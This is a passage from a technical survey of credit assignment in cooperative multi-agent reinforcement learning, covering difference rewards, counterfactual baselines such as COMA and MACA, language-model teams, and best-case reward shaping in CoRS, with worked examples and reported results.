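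A pursuit task on a 10×10 grid shows a similar pattern. Two predators each receive 10 if one moves onto the prey while the other stands next to it in support, and −50 if one moves in without support. On immediate reward alone, attacking is better than waiting if the other predator gives support more than five times out of six. Of the four algorithms Matignon and colleagues compared, plain Q-learners made the fewest captures but also received the fewest penalties, which suggests that they had learned to avoid attacking. The survey also lists unstable policies as a cause, so ranking the actions wrongly may be only part of the explanation.

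The problem also affects methods other than independent Q-learning. *CURO* (Shi and Liu, 2022) reports it both in methods that learn values and in methods that adjust policies directly. QMIX, which uses central information during training, was among the methods that needed help on the paper's tasks.

### When the safe action is the right one

There is a good argument that averaging favours the right action. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains that if the peers' policies are fixed, the policy with the highest average value is a best response to them. If agent 2 always chooses at random, agent 1 should play c, which earns 1.67 per round on average, rather than a, which loses 6.33. The high payoff of (a, a) doesn't matter if agent 2 rarely plays a.

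The ranking is therefore wrong only if the peers stop acting as they did while the agent was collecting its rewards. In the climbing game, agent 2 would have to play action a more than 61% of the time from then on, and agent 1 more than 65%. This is plausible if both agents are still learning and their random moves are exploration that stops when training ends. It is much less plausible if the random moves come from poor sensors or worn wheels, which will still be there after training.

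The gain from switching must also outweigh the losses from failed attempts. Starting from (b, b), each agent loses 37 in a failed attempt at (a, a), because it receives −30 instead of 7. A successful switch gains 4 per round, so making up for one failure takes more than nine rounds at (a, a). If one failed attempt were enough to get the peer to switch, the attempt would be worthwhile only with a discount factor above 0.90. Claus and Boutilier note that agents that discount the future heavily may not want to risk leaving a poor equilibrium.

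The argument for the safe action is weaker when the peers are learners too, because they may be playing safe only in response to one another. Garrido-Merchán calculated where a noisy learning rule ends up in a Stag Hunt whose safe equilibrium is worth 3 and whose other equilibrium is worth 4. As the noise shrank towards zero, the agents were at the safe equilibrium with probability 0.99995. Game theorists call this equilibrium risk-dominant, which in a symmetric game with two actions means that its action does better against a peer that picks each action half the time.

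*Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) reports a similar result for Q-learning. In some games, agents that explore heavily enough and then reduce their exploration to zero end at the risk-dominant equilibrium wherever they started. In others, the outcome depends on how much each agent explores and when.

Averaging is risk-neutral. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that cooperating agents do better if they seek risk by giving more weight to good outcomes, an approach covered in a later section. The argument assumes a shared reward, which gives all agents the same reason to aim for the same joint action. If the mixing weight leaves the agents' rewards different, a peer may have its own reasons not to play its part.

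A designer can partly test whether the peers will keep making errors. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) describes a test for the Stag Hunt and for Overcooked, a game where two agents prepare and deliver soup in a kitchen. After training, the partner takes a fixed action with some probability and otherwise follows its learned policy. The share of the original score that remains shows how much the team depends on a reliable partner. If the score collapses at an error rate the designer expects in real use, the safe action was probably the better choice.

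## Difference rewards and counterfactual baselines

An agent's contribution is easier to see if we compare what happened with what would have happened had the agent acted differently and its peers acted the same. Designers can build this comparison into the reward, so that the agent learns only from the difference, or they can leave the reward unchanged and use the comparison to make the learning updates less noisy.

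### Difference rewards

The difference reward is the group's reward R minus what it would have been if agent i had taken some other action c:

Dᵢ(s, **a**) = R(s, aᵢ, **a**₋ᵢ) − R(s, c, **a**₋ᵢ)

R can be the team's total reward or the averaged peer reward. c is either a default action, such as "stop" for a warehouse robot, or the agent's absence. In the bar problem described earlier, the difference reward was the total minus what the total would have been without the agent.

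The difference reward has alignment, meaning that whatever raises the agent's reward also raises the group's. To see this, keep the state and the peers' actions fixed and compare two of the agent's actions, a and b:

Dᵢ(a) − Dᵢ(b) = [R(a) − R(c)] − [R(b) − R(c)] = R(a) − R(b)

The subtracted term doesn't depend on what the agent did, so it cancels when the agent's possible actions are compared. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, state this result for any subtracted term that depends only on the other agents' moves. They also point out that if every agent does as well as it can on its own reward, no single agent can raise the group's reward by switching actions, but two agents that switch together still might.

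### A fixed default or an average

Since any default gives alignment, the choice of default matters only for noise. Tumer and Wolpert compare two options. The first is a default that the designer fixes in advance. The second replaces the single default with an average over the agent's own actions, so the subtracted term is

Σ πᵢ(c | s) × R(s, c, **a**₋ᵢ)

where πᵢ(c | s) is the probability that agent i takes action c. They call the first version the "Wonderful Life" utility and the second the "Aristocrat" utility, because the second measures how far the agent's action is above its own average. Under mild approximations, the second has the highest learnability of any reward of this form. The first is easier to compute, because it needs only one alternative outcome.

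A poorly chosen default action can lose much of the benefit of a difference reward. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari simulated 100 people who each choose three of four music formats and prefer formats that their friends use. Agents did far worse when the default was no formats than when it was all four. This is probably because all four formats are close to the three an agent actually chooses, so subtracting the default outcome cancels more of the variation that other agents cause.

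The average has its own drawback for Q-learners because, unlike a fixed default, it changes whenever the agent's policy changes. Suppose an agent's three actions give the group 10, 8 and −30. If the agent picks each equally often, the average is −4, and subtracting it gives the actions scores of 14, 12 and −26. Once the agent picks the first action 90% of the time and the others 5% each, the average rises to 7.9 and the first action scores only 2.1. The Q-value of the second action is still 12, so the agent switches to that worse action until it has tried it often enough to correct the value.

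### The junction again

At the junction, agent i yields or pushes, peer j goes with probability p or waits, and the distant peer k receives +5 or −5 at random. Here are i's scores when R is the averaged peer reward:

| Joint action of i and j | Averaged peer reward | Difference reward, default "push" | Difference reward, average over i's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| i yields, j goes | 3 or −2 | 1 | 0.5 |
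| i yields, j waits | 2.5 or −2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| i pushes, j goes | 2 or −3 | 0 | −0.5 |
| i pushes, j waits | 2.5 or −2.5 | 0 | 0 |

The last column assumes that i yields half the time. Peer k's reward is the same whatever i does, so it cancels out of both difference rewards. With p = 0.5, agent i needed about 200 trials of each action to rank them using the averaged peer reward. With the difference rewards, it needs four using the default "push" and two using the average.

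But the score still depends on whether j goes, and yielding still beats pushing by p on average. The subtraction removes the part of the signal unrelated to agent i and leaves the part that comes from the interaction between i and its peers. That remaining part still drifts if j changes its policy.

The difference reward therefore solves more of the problem in some games than in others. In the separable case, where the signal splits into a term for the agent and a term for its peers, the peers' term cancels. In Willis and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, with the peer's payoff as R and defection as the default, the difference reward for cooperating is 3 in every round, so one trial is enough to measure it.

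In the climbing game, by contrast, the reward depends almost entirely on the interaction between the agents' actions. With c as the default and a peer that chooses at random, agent 1's average scores for a, b and c are −8, −7.33 and 0. Each is 1.67 lower than before, so agent 1 still wrongly ranks c first.

### Evidence for difference rewards

Tumer and Wolpert tested both versions on a problem of combining faulty sensors. Each sensor has a fixed error, and one agent per sensor decides whether to include it. The group tries to bring the average error of the included sensors close to zero. The agents were simple learners with 200 time steps, and each result averages 1,000 runs. With 100 agents, those that learned from the group's reward did very poorly, and a simple greedy search beat them. Agents that used the average over their own actions did best. With 1,000 agents, these agents beat the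 greedy search by up to a factor of 20, and only they took advantage of the larger choice of sensors. The agents with a fixed default improved with team size only about as much as random selection did.

A fixed default worked well in a bin-packing problem that Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari studied. Each of 20 agents placed one item in a bin, and the group tried to use as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, learners with the shared reward used 7.84 bins on average, while the same learners with the difference reward used 3.52. Learners with the difference reward came within one bin of the best value in 64% of runs, while those with the shared reward never did.

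In these experiments, the computer could calculate the group's reward for actions that nobody took, but often no formula for that reward exists. Proper and Tumer (2013), in *Multiagent Learning with a Noisy Global Reward Signal*, trained a model of the group's reward, using either linear functions or neural networks, and used it to calculate the differences. Compared with learning directly from the group's reward, this raised the reward by nearly 200% in a version of the bar problem and cut costs by 25% in air traffic control.

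### Removing the noise from exploration

A difference reward still includes the effects of the peers' random exploration. *Counterfactual Exploration for Improving Multiagent Learning* (Colby, Kharaghani and colleagues, 2015) shows that agents can come to depend on that exploration. The agents had to choose amounts that added up to a target, and each explored 10% of the time. After 1,000 episodes, the experimenters froze the policies and replaced a varying share of the agents with random ones. The team performed best when about 10% of the agents acted at random, and worse when none did.

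The CLEAN method moves exploration out of the shared environment. Every agent takes the action it currently thinks best, and then privately calculates what the group would have received if it had taken a random action c instead of a default c′:

Cᵢ = R(c, **a**\*₋ᵢ) − R(c′, **a**\*₋ᵢ)

Here **a**\*₋ᵢ denotes the actions that the peers currently prefer. The agent learns the value of c without taking it, so its peers never see its exploration.

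CLEAN solves the problem from the previous section, in which action a, worth 11 if all agents choose it, looks bad because someone is always exploring. Once all agents prefer a, CLEAN scores it as worth 11 however large the team is. But CLEAN doesn't help agents that prefer the wrong actions to begin with. In the climbing game, two agents that both prefer c still move to (b, b) and stay there, as ordinary Q-learners tend to do.

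To compute exact CLEAN rewards, each agent must know everyone's actions and the formula for the group's reward. Colby and colleagues therefore tested an approximation in which each agent receives only the group's reward after each step. The agent keeps a running average of that reward for each of its own actions and uses the difference between two averages as its CLEAN reward. An independent learner would compute the same averages, so the agent gets no true counterfactual. The approximation helps because the data contain no exploratory actions. However, the agent gets new information about an action only when it takes that action as its preferred one.

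Colby and colleagues tested the approximation on the sensor problem with 1,000 agents, averaging over 400 runs. It achieved 98% of the improvement that exact CLEAN rewards made over the difference reward. It beat both the difference reward and the group's reward in this test and at every team size from 100 to 5,000 agents. With a higher learning rate, it also beat exact CLEAN rewards. They explain that agents with exact CLEAN rewards often change their policies at the same moment, each assuming that the others will keep theirs, while the approximation makes agents switch at different times.

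On the target-sum problem, the approximation's performance depended on how much damage one exploring agent could do. With 1,000 agents and 15 possible amounts, it beat the difference reward and reached 94% of exact CLEAN's performance. With 10 possible amounts, it reached only 78% of the difference reward's performance, because exploration did less harm than the errors in the approximation.

### Rewards that arrive later

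The proof of alignment covers one time step. Over several steps, the state depends on the agent's earlier actions, so the subtracted term in a later step does too, and the cancellation can fail.

In the example of the robot that gives way, its peer reaches the goal six steps later and receives 3. The peer would have received that 3 whatever the first robot did at that later step, so the difference reward subtracts it. The first robot gets credit for the immediate effect of giving way but not for the delivery it made possible.

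To keep this credit, the comparison has to cover the full return that follows each action. A Q-value for the joint action estimates that return, and the second use of counterfactuals relies on this Q-value.

### Subtracting a baseline

Policy-gradient methods change the parameters of agent i's policy by

∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | s) × signal

where ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | s) is the direction in which the parameters must move to make the chosen action more probable. With a shared reward, the signal is the team's reward. A baseline b is a number that the algorithm subtracts from the signal.

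If b doesn't depend on the action that the agent sampled, the subtraction leaves the expected update unchanged. Keep the peers' actions fixed, so that b is a constant, and average its contribution over the agent's actions:

Σ πᵢ(a | s) × ∇ log πᵢ(a | s) × b = b × Σ ∇ πᵢ(a | s) = b × ∇ 1 = 0

The first step uses the identity π × ∇ log π = ∇π. The second holds because the probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. For example, suppose an agent yields with probability 0.8 and its policy has a single parameter, the log-odds of yielding. Yielding moves the parameter by 0.2 times the signal, and pushing moves it by −0.8 times the signal. A constant signal of 10 therefore contributes 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0 on average.

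Ben-Gal and Tong prove this under a weaker condition. The baseline may be random and may depend on the peers' actions, as long as its expected value does not depend on the agent's own action. Their proof also covers an inaccurate baseline, because an error that does not depend on the agent's action contributes zero to the gradient on average.

So a baseline can help only by reducing the noise in the updates. At the junction, with i and j each choosing between their two actions at random, the expected update to i's log-odds of yielding is 0.125. Single updates from the averaged peer reward have a standard deviation of about 1.26. If i subtracts the average over its own actions, with its peers' outcomes fixed, every update is 0.25 when j goes and 0 when j waits. The standard deviation falls to 0.125, all of it due to j's random choice.

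### How COMA works

COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, is the best-known method of this kind. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues published it in 2018. It applies the average over an agent's own actions to Q-values, and it uses central information during training:

1. The agents act for a while with their current policies, and the algorithm records the states, joint actions and shared rewards.
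2. A central critic, which is a neural network that sees the full state and the joint action, learns the Q-value Q(s, **a**) from these records.
3. For each agent and time step, the critic keeps the peers' recorded actions fixed and estimates the value of every action that the agent could have taken.
4. The algorithm averages these values, weighting each by the agent's probability of choosing that action. The result is the agent's counterfactual baseline.
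5. It subtracts the baseline from the value of the action that the agent did take. The difference is called the advantage.
6. The agent makes its action more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The algorithm then collects new records, because the old ones came from old policies.

Suppose that, given agent j's action, the critic's estimated value is 1.0 for yielding and 0.2 for pushing, and agent i yields 75% of the time. The baseline is 0.75 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8, so the advantage is 0.2 for yielding and −0.6 for pushing. The critic is no longer needed after training, since each agent acts on its own policy.

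### The baseline with the least noise

COMA's average is not the baseline that gives the least noise. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, give the formula for the best one:

b\* = E[ ‖g‖² × R ] / E[ ‖g‖² ]

where g is ∇ log πᵢ and ‖g‖² is its squared length. The best baseline is also an average of the rewards, but it gives more weight to actions that cause large updates, and those are usually the rare ones.

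The difference can be large once a policy has nearly settled. Suppose agent i yields 90% of the time, and that yielding earns 1 and pushing earns 0. The expected update is 0.09. COMA's baseline is 0.9, so yielding produces an update of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and pushing produces one of −0.9 × −0.9 = 0.81. The best baseline is 0.1, which makes both updates 0.09 and so removes the noise. With no baseline, the updates are 0.1 and 0, which is also much less noisy than with COMA's. Adding 5 to both rewards would reverse that last comparison, because the updates with COMA's baseline would be as noisy as before and those with no baseline would be more than six times noisier than that.

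Zhao and Xie (2025), in *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that the best baseline is usually infeasible to compute in complex tasks. They show that it differs from the policy average by a term that depends on how strongly rewards correlate with update sizes.

### COMA's record and baselines for groups

COMA has performed poorly in later comparisons. Zhao and Xie tested it on 11 tasks from two versions of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which a team of learning units fights an enemy team. They ran all methods in the same training framework, so the methods differed mainly in how they calculated the advantage, and used five random seeds per task. COMA won between 0% and 7% of its battles. MAPPO, whose baseline averages over the actions of all agents at once and so doesn't isolate any one agent's contribution, won between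 40% and 99.5%.

Researchers have proposed several reasons for the gap between COMA and MAPPO. Zhao and Xie cite an argument that COMA ranks actions wrongly, as the climbing game would suggest. Huang (2027), in *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control*, blames the waste of discarding old data. Neither reason explains the gap, because the two baselines give the same expected update, by the proof above, and MAPPO discards its data too.

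Errors in COMA's critic might explain this. The proof covers only the term that COMA subtracts. The first term, the value of the chosen action, also comes from the critic, and errors in that value can change the expected update. Ben-Gal and Tong similarly say that subtracting a learned baseline from a real reward is safe however poor the baseline is, but they give no such guarantee for the difference between two learned values. Zhao and Xie's experiments don't test this explanation.

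Zhao and Xie's method, MACA, extends the baseline to groups. They give the example of a warehouse where robots A, B and C carry a fridge together while D does nothing. Suppose each of the three lifts with probability 0.5, and the team receives 1 only if all three lift. When they succeed, A's individual baseline is 0.5, because with B and C lifting, the fridge would have moved half the time. A baseline that averages over all three robots' actions is 0.125, so the advantage for this rare joint success is 0.875 instead of 0.5. But the group baseline also brings back some of the peers' noise, since A's advantage is now −0.125 instead of 0 when it lifts and C doesn't.

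MACA combines three baselines for each agent:

- the average over the agent's own actions, as in COMA
- the average over everyone's actions, as in MAPPO
- the average over the actions of the agent and the peers most closely connected to it

It identifies the connected peers from the critic's attention weights, which indicate how strongly the network relates one agent to another. It also learns how much to weight each baseline in each state. All three baselines average over the agent's own action, so combining them still leaves the expected update unchanged.

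MACA won between 63% and 100% of battles. On the six tasks from the newer version, it won 63% to 79%, while the best of the other methods on each task won 40% to 61%. With only the individual baseline, win rates were below 1% on both tasks where Zhao and Xie tried it, but removing that baseline from the full method lowered the win rate from 87% to 78% on one task and from 76% to 62% on the other.

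### Teams of language models

Counterfactual credit has become popular for training teams of language models, which often receive a single reward for the final answer. Li and colleagues studied pairs in which a Thinker writes reasoning that a Solver reads before answering a mathematics problem. A shared reward treats both the same, even if the Solver ignored the Thinker's reasoning.

An alternative is to have the Solver also answer the problem without the Thinker's help, then subtract the solo score from the pair's score to get the Thinker's reward. The Thinker gets credit if the pair is right and the Solver alone is wrong, no credit if both attempts are right, and blame if only the solo attempt is right. The Solver needs a different signal, because without the Solver there would be no answer to compare.

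The solo attempt doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote, so subtracting its result leaves the Thinker's expected update unchanged. Li and colleagues prove that the subtraction lowers the update's variance if the solo result is closer to the best baseline b\* than zero is, after weighting by the squared size of the updates. For rewards of 0 and 1 and a single, independent solo attempt per problem, this condition becomes b\* ≥ 0.5. Subtracting the solo result therefore tends to add noise on problems that the pair usually gets wrong.

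The results are mixed. With one training algorithm, counterfactual credit beat the shared reward on all four models tested, which had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points on 500 problems similar to the training data. The chance variation between two such scores is about 3 points. On a smaller set of competition problems, counterfactual credit scored 10 to 15 points higher for three models and 12.5 points lower for the fourth. Under another algorithm, one model scored lower with counterfactual credit on the 500 problems, at 84.4% against 87.0%. Li and colleagues ran each setting once and advise caution about small differences. Counterfactual credit also used more computation because it had to grade the solo attempts.

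### When removing an agent changes the gradient

Ben-Gal and Tong study teams in which a router picks one of the agents' answers. An agent can be taken out of the comparison by averaging over the answers it might have given, or by deleting it and letting the router choose among the rest. They show that averaging always leaves the expected update unchanged, while deletion is guaranteed to do so only if the full team is compared with the team without that one agent.

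Measuring an agent's contribution after deleting one of its teammates means comparing two teams that don't exist. Suppose a team has three agents and the router always picks the third. The first agent's answers have no effect on the team's reward, so its expected update should be zero. If we delete the third agent before measuring the first agent's contribution, the router has to choose between the first two, and the first agent's answers matter. Its update then improves a team that nobody will use. The Shapley value, which divides credit by averaging an agent's contribution over all the orders in which the team could have formed, can have the same fault when it is computed by deleting agents.

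Rewarding only the agent whose answer the router picked causes a related problem. Suppose two agents both answer correctly and the router picks the first 80% of the time. The first agent's average reward is 0.8, although the team would do just as well without it. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that this bias in the update comes from the reward the agent takes from its competitors. In the experiment with teams of nine described earlier, the router chose at random, which removes this bias. The counterfactual signal still did better in 21 of 30 comparisons, but that is too few to rule out chance.

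Estimating the counterfactual can also make the updates noisy again. The system grades only the answer that the router picks, so Ben-Gal and Tong had to estimate what the others would have earned. In teams of three, updates based on the exact contribution had 0.37 times the variance of updates based on the shared reward. A standard correction for the missing grades raised this to 1.9 times early in training and 15.4 times later, because it divides by the probability that the router picks an answer, which is very small for most answers when the router is confident. Without that division, the variance was 0.73 times that of the shared-reward updates.

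### Agents that act in turn

When agents act one after another, the later ones react to what the earlier ones did, so we can't measure an agent's effect by changing its action while keeping all its peers' actions fixed. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the earlier agents' actions fixed and averages over the later agents' responses. An agent's credit is the team's expected reward after its action minus the expected reward just before it.

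Testing every alternative in the real environment would take many extra trials, so COSAC fits a simple model of the team's reward to the recorded data, with one term for each agent's action. It then samples possible continuations from the current policies and scores them with the model. This takes more computation but requires no additional rewards from the environment.

Deshmukh and colleagues tested COSAC in a simulated game where they could calculate each agent's true credit. In teams of 10, COSAC's regret, the reward lost compared with the best possible, was 0.102, compared with 0.125 for the shared reward. In teams of two, the shared reward did slightly better, with a regret of 0.116 compared with COSAC's 0.125. A method that replayed alternatives in the real environment had a regret of more than 0.24 at every team size, because the replays used up much of its budget.

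The simple model fails when the reward depends only on a combination of actions. In a game where two agents score if their numbers are both odd or both even, neither agent's number is better or worse on its own. COSAC's regret there was 0.144, worse than the shared reward's 0.104. Adding a term for each pair of actions reduced COSAC's regret to 0.084, but the number of terms grows quickly with the number of agents and actions.

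On teams of four language models that wrote programs in turn, COSAC reduced regret during training by 61% compared with the shared reward. One of the ten programming tasks accounted for 81% of the improvement, and without it the reduction was 24%. COSAC did better than the shared reward on four tasks, worse on four and the same on two.

### What the comparison costs

Every method in this section needs an estimate of what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. A simulator, if available, can provide one by returning to the same state and trying another action. With 20 robots that have five moves each, replacing each robot's move with a fixed default takes up to 20 extra evaluations per time step. Averaging over each robot's moves takes 80, since each has four moves it didn't make. Simulating each alternative to the end of the task would take many more. Huang considers repeated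 simulation infeasible when the states are continuous, and adds that choosing a default action requires knowledge of the task.

A learned critic doesn't need the simulator, but it has to estimate values for joint actions, whose number grows exponentially with the number of agents. *Disentangling Successor Features for Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Van Stralen and colleagues, 2022) attributes COMA's difficulty with many agents to this growth. The paper's central critic estimates only the value of the state, and each agent learns which features of its observations relate to its own contribution.

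The critic is also least reliable on actions that the agents rarely take, which is where the counterfactual depends on it most. Suppose an agent takes an action 2% of the time and the critic overestimates that action's value by 20. COMA's baseline is then too high by 0.4, which makes every other action look slightly worse. When the agent takes the overestimated action, the computed advantage is too high by 19.6, and the update pushes the agent strongly towards that action. More data on the action will eventually correct the critic, but the agent may be misled for a while before then.

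The problem is worse with continuous actions, such as steering angles, because the agent never tries most of them. Huang's method, SAFE, takes the default action from the agent's own past actions, which the critic has already seen. In a simulated driving task with two to seven cooperating cars, SAFE's collision rate was 3% to 9%, while COMA's was 42% to 100%. But COMA could only choose among five coarse manoeuvres while SAFE could steer precisely, so the difference in controls may explain much of the gap. In a fairer comparison with three cars, where every method could steer freely, SAFE still did better than a continuous version of COMA and a method that always used driving straight ahead as the default. Each result comes from three runs.

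## Best-case and worst-case aggregation over the peers' actions

Difference rewards and counterfactual baselines keep the peers' actual actions in the calculation, so an agent's score can still change with what its peers do. A designer can remove this dependence by considering everything the peers could do alongside an action and keeping only the best or the worst result:

best case: Iᵢ(s, aᵢ) = max over **a**₋ᵢ of [1 / (n − 1)] × Σ rⱼ(s, aᵢ, **a**₋ᵢ)

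worst case: Iᵢ(s, aᵢ) = min over **a**₋ᵢ of [1 / (n − 1)] × Σ rⱼ(s, aᵢ, **a**₋ᵢ)

The best-case and worst-case results depend only on the state and the agent's own action, so the same action in the same state always gets the same score. The peers' choices add no noise to it, and their learning doesn't make it drift.

### The junction without p

At the junction, peer j goes with probability p. The distant peer k's reward averages zero whatever i and j do, so we can count it as zero.

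| Agent i's action | Average | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 0.5p | 0.5 | 0 |
| Push | −0.5p | 0 | −0.5 |
| Lead of yielding | p | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With either the maximum or the minimum, the peer reward for yielding is 0.5 higher than for pushing, whatever p is. This makes the mixing weight w easier to choose. If pushing saves i a delay worth 0.3, yielding has the higher mixed reward for any w above 0.375. With the averaged peer reward, that threshold rose from 0.25 to 0.75 as p fell from 0.9 to 0.1.

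A fixed lead can be the less accurate one. If j almost never goes, yielding barely helps j, but i still yields as if j went half the time.

The three ways of scoring agree when the peer signal is the sum of a term F that depends only on the agent's action and a term G that depends only on the peers' actions. The maximum of F + G over the peers' actions is F plus the maximum of G, and the same holds for the minimum, so two of the agent's actions always differ in score by their difference in F. The choice of aggregation therefore matters only when the effect of the agent's action on the signal depends on what the peers do.

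### The squeeze

Suppose i has a third action, squeeze, in which it drives into the junction but leaves a narrow gap. Peer j also has a third action, swerve. If i squeezes, j receives 2 for swerving and −10 for any other action.

| Agent i's action | j goes | j waits | j swerves | Best-case signal | Worst-case signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Push | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
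| Squeeze | −10 | −10 | 2 | 1 | −5 |

Squeezing ranks first under the maximum even if j never swerves, and last under the minimum even if j always does. If j swerves with probability q and goes otherwise, squeezing has the higher average score only when q is above 0.85.

The best action for i depends on whether j will learn. Swerving is j's best response to a squeeze, and if the agents settle on squeezing and swerving, j gets 2 per encounter, compared with 1 when i yields and j goes. But while j still chooses at random, it loses 6 on average each time i squeezes.

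The climbing game shows the advantage of the maximum. Agent 1's highest possible rewards for a, b and c are 11, 7 and 5, and agent 2's are 11, 7 and 6, so two agents that score actions by their best case both choose a and receive 11. The lowest possible rewards are −30, −30 and 0 for both agents, so agents that score actions by their worst case both choose c and receive 5. In the penalty game, however, a and c both have a best case of 10. The maximum does not determine which one to choose, and the agents receive the penalty if they choose differently.

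### Cooperative Reward Shaping

Song and colleagues use the best case in Cooperative Reward Shaping, or CoRS, their method for robots on a grid. Each robot learns from

(1 − w) × rᵢ + w × max over **a**₋ᵢ of [1 / (n − 1)] × Σ rⱼ(s, aᵢ, **a**₋ᵢ)

With the maximum, robot 1's optimal move in the collision example always has a peer score of −0.070, because the move is scored as if robot 2 makes the matching move.

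In another example, robot 1 can move up or right, and both moves bring it closer to its goal. If it moves right, robot 2 can also move towards its goal and receive −0.070. If robot 1 moves up, the same move by robot 2 would cause a collision, and robot 2's best remaining reward is −0.075. With w = 0.5, robot 1's mixed reward is −0.070 for moving right and −0.0725 for moving up, so it moves right and avoids blocking robot 2.

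The gap is larger over a whole route. Song and colleagues compare two routes that each take robot 1 three steps, so its own rewards add up to −0.21 on both. When robot 1 takes the first route, robot 2 also needs three steps. On the second, robot 1 blocks robot 2, which then needs three moves and a wait, so robot 2's rewards add up to −0.285. With w = 0.5 and no discounting, robot 1's mixed total is −0.21 on the first route and −0.2475 on the second.

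### The theorem at w = 1/2

Song and colleagues also prove a theorem about this reward. Because a chain of robots that affect one another is hard to analyse, they merge all of robot i's peers into one virtual peer. Its action is the peers' joint action, its reward is their average reward, and its members never collide with one another. The theorem has two assumptions:

1. A robot receives 0 for staying on its goal, the same negative reward for every move and every wait elsewhere, and a lower reward for a collision.
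2. Neither robot i nor any of its peers reaches a goal during the period in question.

The merged peer learns from the same kind of mixed reward. With w = 1/2, any action that is best according to robot i's Q-values can be paired with one that is best according to the merged peer's Q-values, so that the two actions together maximise the total reward of robot i and the merged peer.

The proof shows that robot i's mixed return along any route is at least half of the combined return, because the best case is never lower than what the peers actually receive. Without collisions, the mixed return equals half of the combined return, because everyone receives the same penalty at every step and nobody could have done better. The best routes have no collisions, so the route that maximises robot i's mixed return also maximises the combined return.

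This result is weaker than it seems. If every step without a collision carries the same penalty and no robot arrives, all routes without collisions have the same total reward over a given period. The theorem therefore shows that the robots avoid collisions, but not that they make way for one another, as they do in both examples. A selfish robot would avoid collisions too, because it is also penalised for them.

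The theorem also leaves open how the robots choose between equally good joint actions. Two robots that can pass each other on either side each have two best moves, and they can collide if their choices don't match. Song and colleagues point out that the merged peer cooperates perfectly with itself, which separate robots may not do, and that 1/2 is not always the best weight.

### One neighbour at a time

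The exact maximum is expensive to compute. Each robot has five moves, so n peers have 5ⁿ joint actions. CoRS simplifies the calculation in two ways. It considers only the neighbours within two grid steps, because robots further apart cannot collide in the next step. It also takes the maximum for each neighbour separately:

Iᵢ ≈ [1 / |Nᵢ|] × Σ max over aⱼ of rⱼ(s, aᵢ, aⱼ)

Here Nᵢ is the set of robot i's neighbours, |Nᵢ| is their number, and the sum runs over them. At most 12 robots fit within two steps of robot i. Twelve neighbours have about 244 million joint actions, but the shortcut needs only 60 reward calculations for each of robot i's actions.

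The peers may be unable to achieve their separate maxima together. Suppose neighbours j and k both want to enter the same free cell. Each could do so alone and receive −0.070, so the shortcut gives an average of −0.070. But one of them has to wait, so the best possible average is −0.0725. If robot i has another move that leaves each neighbour a different free cell, the shortcut gives both moves the same score, although the second is better for the neighbours. The error is small on this grid because the penalty for waiting is small, but it could be large in a task where two peers compete for something valuable.

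### Tests on crowded maps

Song and colleagues added CoRS to DHC (Distributed Heuristic Coordination), an existing method in which robots learn by independent Q-learning and exchange messages with their neighbours. Training began with one robot on a 10×10 map. Whenever the success rate passed 90%, they added a robot or enlarged the map, up to 10 robots on a 40×40 map. They also tuned w by changing it slightly, training further and checking whether the total reward rose. The final w was 0.1675, well below the 1/2 in the theorem.

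They then ran 200 test cases per setting on maps where obstacles filled 30% of the cells. The comparison included DCC (Decision Causal Communication), in which robots learn which neighbours to communicate with, and ODrM\*, a central planner with information about the whole map. The table shows the success rates on the more crowded maps:

| Map | Robots | DHC | DHC with CoRS | DCC | ODrM\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
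| 40×40 | 32 | 92% | 96% | 94% | 100% |
| 40×40 | 64 | 64% | 89% | 91% | 92% |
| 80×80 | 64 | 87% | 93% | 92% | 100% |
| 80×80 | 128 | 40% | 83% | 81% | 100% |

CoRS and DCC performed about equally well, since with 200 cases a difference between two rates near 90% has a standard error of about 3 points. DCC needed fewer steps on average in six of the 11 settings and CoRS in the other five. The largest gap was with 64 robots on the smaller map, where DCC took 136 steps and CoRS 151. But CoRS changes only the training rewards, while DCC needs a more complicated communication system.

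The gains over plain DHC, 25 points with 64 robots on the smaller map and 43 points with 128 on the larger one, are far too large to be chance, but the best-case signal may not have caused all of them. With only four robots on the 40×40 map, where they would seldom meet, CoRS still cut the average number of steps from 64 to 50, which better cooperation can hardly explain. Song and colleagues also raised the reward for moving towards the goal slightly above its value in earlier work, and they trained the network further while adjusting w. Either change could shorten a lone robot's route.

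The experiment compared the maximum with the average only by training loss, using 10 robots on a 10×10 map. The loss measures how far the network's Q-values are from the targets it is learning. It was much lower with the best-case signal, which supports the claim that this signal is easier to learn. But an easily predicted signal can still favour the wrong actions, and the experiment didn't measure how many robots reached their goals. The average also covered all peers while the maximum covered only neighbours, and leaving out distant peers would reduce the noise even without the maximum.

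### What still varies under the maximum

Robot i's own reward still depends on its peers' actions. Suppose it has one peer and w = 0.1675. If the peer makes the wrong move and the two collide, robot i's mixed reward falls by 0.43 under the averaged peer reward and by 0.36 under the best-case signal. The best-case signal removes only about a sixth of the drop because most of it comes from robot i's own penalty. If the peer hits a shelf on its own, robot i's mixed reward falls by 0.07 under the averaged peer reward and doesn't change under the best-case signal. Removing this drop is useful because it is about 17 times the difference in mixed reward between a step towards robot i's goal and a step away from it.

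The best-case signal also leaves noise and drift in the look-ahead term of the Q-value, because the next state still depends on where the peers go.

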